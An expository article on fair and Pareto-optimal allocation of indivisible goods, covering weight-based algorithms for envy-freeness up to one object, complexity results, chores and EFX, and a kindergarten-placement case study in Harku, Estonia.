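In 2018, Siddharth Barman, Sanath Kumar Krishnamurthy and Rohit Vaish found an algorithm that avoids the hard problem of checking whether an allocation is Pareto optimal by working with allocations that have supporting weights.

The weights define prices, where each object costs its highest weighted value. Agent *i*'s own bundle costs exactly $\lambda_i u_i(p(i))$, and any other bundle *S* costs at least $\lambda_i u_i(S)$. So if her bundle costs at least as much as another agent's bundle without one of its objects, she values hers at least as much as that reduced bundle. An allocation with weights is therefore envy-free up to one object if no bundle, after we remove its most expensive object, costs more than the cheapest bundle.

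In outline, the algorithm starts with each object going to whoever values it most, and then helps the agent with the cheapest bundle. If she ties with another agent for an object's highest weighted value, the object can move to her without any change in the weights. Otherwise, the algorithm raises her weight until she ties for something new or the prices are balanced enough. If ties link her to other agents, their weights rise along with hers. In the example, with starting weights of 3 for everyone, this takes three steps:

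| Step | Allocation | Weights | Cost of the bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (o1 o2 o3 \| o5 \| o4) | 3, 3, 3 | 84, 12, 18 |
| raise agent 2's weight until she ties for o3 | unchanged | 3, 4, 3 | 84, 16, 18 |
| move o3 to agent 2 | (o1 o2 \| o3 o5 \| o4) | 3, 4, 3 | 72, 28, 18 |
| raise agent 3's weight | unchanged | 3, 4, 4 | 72, 28, 24 |

Without o1, agent 1's bundle costs 24, the same as the cheapest bundle, so the algorithm stops. The utilities are 24, 7 and 6. Agent 2 values agent 1's bundle at 14, but at only 4 without o1.

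Limiting the search to allocations with weights would rule out some solutions if we required full envy-freeness. Suppose that agent 1 values three objects at 2, 4 and 2, and agent 2 values them at 1, 4 and 3. The allocation (o1 o3 | o2) is envy-free and Pareto optimal, with utilities 4 and 4. But the four allocations with weights give utilities of 0 and 8, 2 and 7, 6 and 3, or 8 and 0. Each gives one agent less than half of her total value for the objects, so none of them is envy-free. The limit does no harm if we require only envy-freeness up to one object, because Barman and his coauthors also proved that some allocation with weights always satisfies it.

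### How fast the search can be

Barman and his coauthors gave a pseudo-polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees Pareto optimality. They also proved that an allocation with weights always exists, but their proof gave no method for finding one. Murhekar and Garg, in *On Fair and Efficient Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, gave a pseudo-polynomial-time algorithm for this. The search takes polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed. Jin and Tao report that the same is true if each agent uses only a fixed number of different values. Bu and Tao cite nothing faster than pseudo-polynomial time for the general case.

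The search is unlikely to be NP-hard, however. If a fast method for it also gave a fast method for an NP-complete problem, every "no" answer to that problem would have a short proof, consisting of the allocations that the search returned along the way and their weights. Anyone could verify these allocations quickly and repeat the rest of the computation, so NP would equal coNP. Finding an allocation that is both fair in this weaker sense and Pareto optimal may turn out to be easy, even though checking whether an arbitrary allocation is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete.

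Fairness and Pareto optimality are also compatible when the items are tasks that nobody wants. *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (2025) proves that there is always an allocation that is both envy-free up to one task and fractionally Pareto optimal, a stronger condition than Pareto optimality. When the number of agents is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an allocation that is Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one task.

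A stricter fairness requirement can be incompatible with Pareto optimality. Suppose envy must disappear whichever object we remove from the other bundle. Agent 1 values three objects at 2, 1 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 2, 0 and 1. In every Pareto optimal allocation, agent 1 has o2, agent 2 has o3, and one of them also has o1. The agent without o1 values her own bundle at 1 and o1 at 2, so she envies the agent with o1 even after we remove the other object from that agent's bundle. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) contains an example with four agents and eight objects where the two requirements conflict even though every agent values every object positively.

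When utilities are not additive, Pareto optimality can conflict even with the weaker condition, envy-freeness up to one object. Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar (2026), in *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity*, study submodular utilities, under which an object adds no more to a bundle than to any smaller bundle inside it. They give an example with two agents and six objects in which no Pareto optimal allocation is envy-free up to one object. For three agents, deciding whether an allocation with both properties exists is NP-hard.

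### Kindergarten places in Harku

A planner may want a Pareto optimal allocation that also serves a goal other than fairness, such as short journeys to school. *Complexity of finding Pareto-efficient allocations of highest welfare* (Biró and Gudmundsson, 2020) considers a planner who gives a score to every pairing of a child with a place and wants the Pareto optimal allocation with the highest total score.

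Each child gets one place, so checking Pareto optimality is easy, but finding the best Pareto optimal allocation is NP-hard. This is true even if only one pairing of a child with a place has a score above zero, because the planner then has to decide whether any Pareto optimal allocation gives that child that place.

The easy check does, however, allow the planner to write the whole problem as one integer programme. Biró and Gudmundsson include a price for every place among the variables, with three conditions:

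- A place that nobody takes costs nothing.
- A place that a child prefers to her own costs more than hers.
- A place that she likes equally costs at least as much as hers.

They prove that such prices exist exactly when the allocation is Pareto optimal. The programme therefore searches for an allocation together with a short proof that it is optimal. When agents receive bundles and have additive utilities, short proofs of this kind cannot exist for every Pareto optimal allocation unless NP = coNP.

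Biró and Gudmundsson applied the programme to the 2016 kindergarten allocation in Harku, Estonia, where 152 children needed places and seven kindergartens had 155. The scores favoured short distances:

| Method | Average distance | Families with their first choice | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| shortest total distance | 3,024 m | 80 | no |
| shortest total distance among Pareto optimal allocations | 3,171 m | 106 | yes |
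| deferred acceptance, with priority for families who live closer | 3,398 m | 102 | no |
| trading cycles, with the same priority | 3,789 m | 102 | yes |

Deferred acceptance is a common procedure for allocating school places. It ensures that no family loses a place it wants to a family with lower priority, but in Harku, two families could still have gained by swapping places.

Requiring Pareto optimality added about 150 metres to the average journey and gave 26 more families their first choice. The programme had more than 1,000 variables and constraints but took only seconds to solve.

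One drawback is that families can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose two families both rank three places in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, and the planner would rather fill *b* than *c*. If the family that would get *b* claims to prefer *c* to *b*, the planner can fill *b* only by giving it to the other family, so the family that misreported gets *a*.
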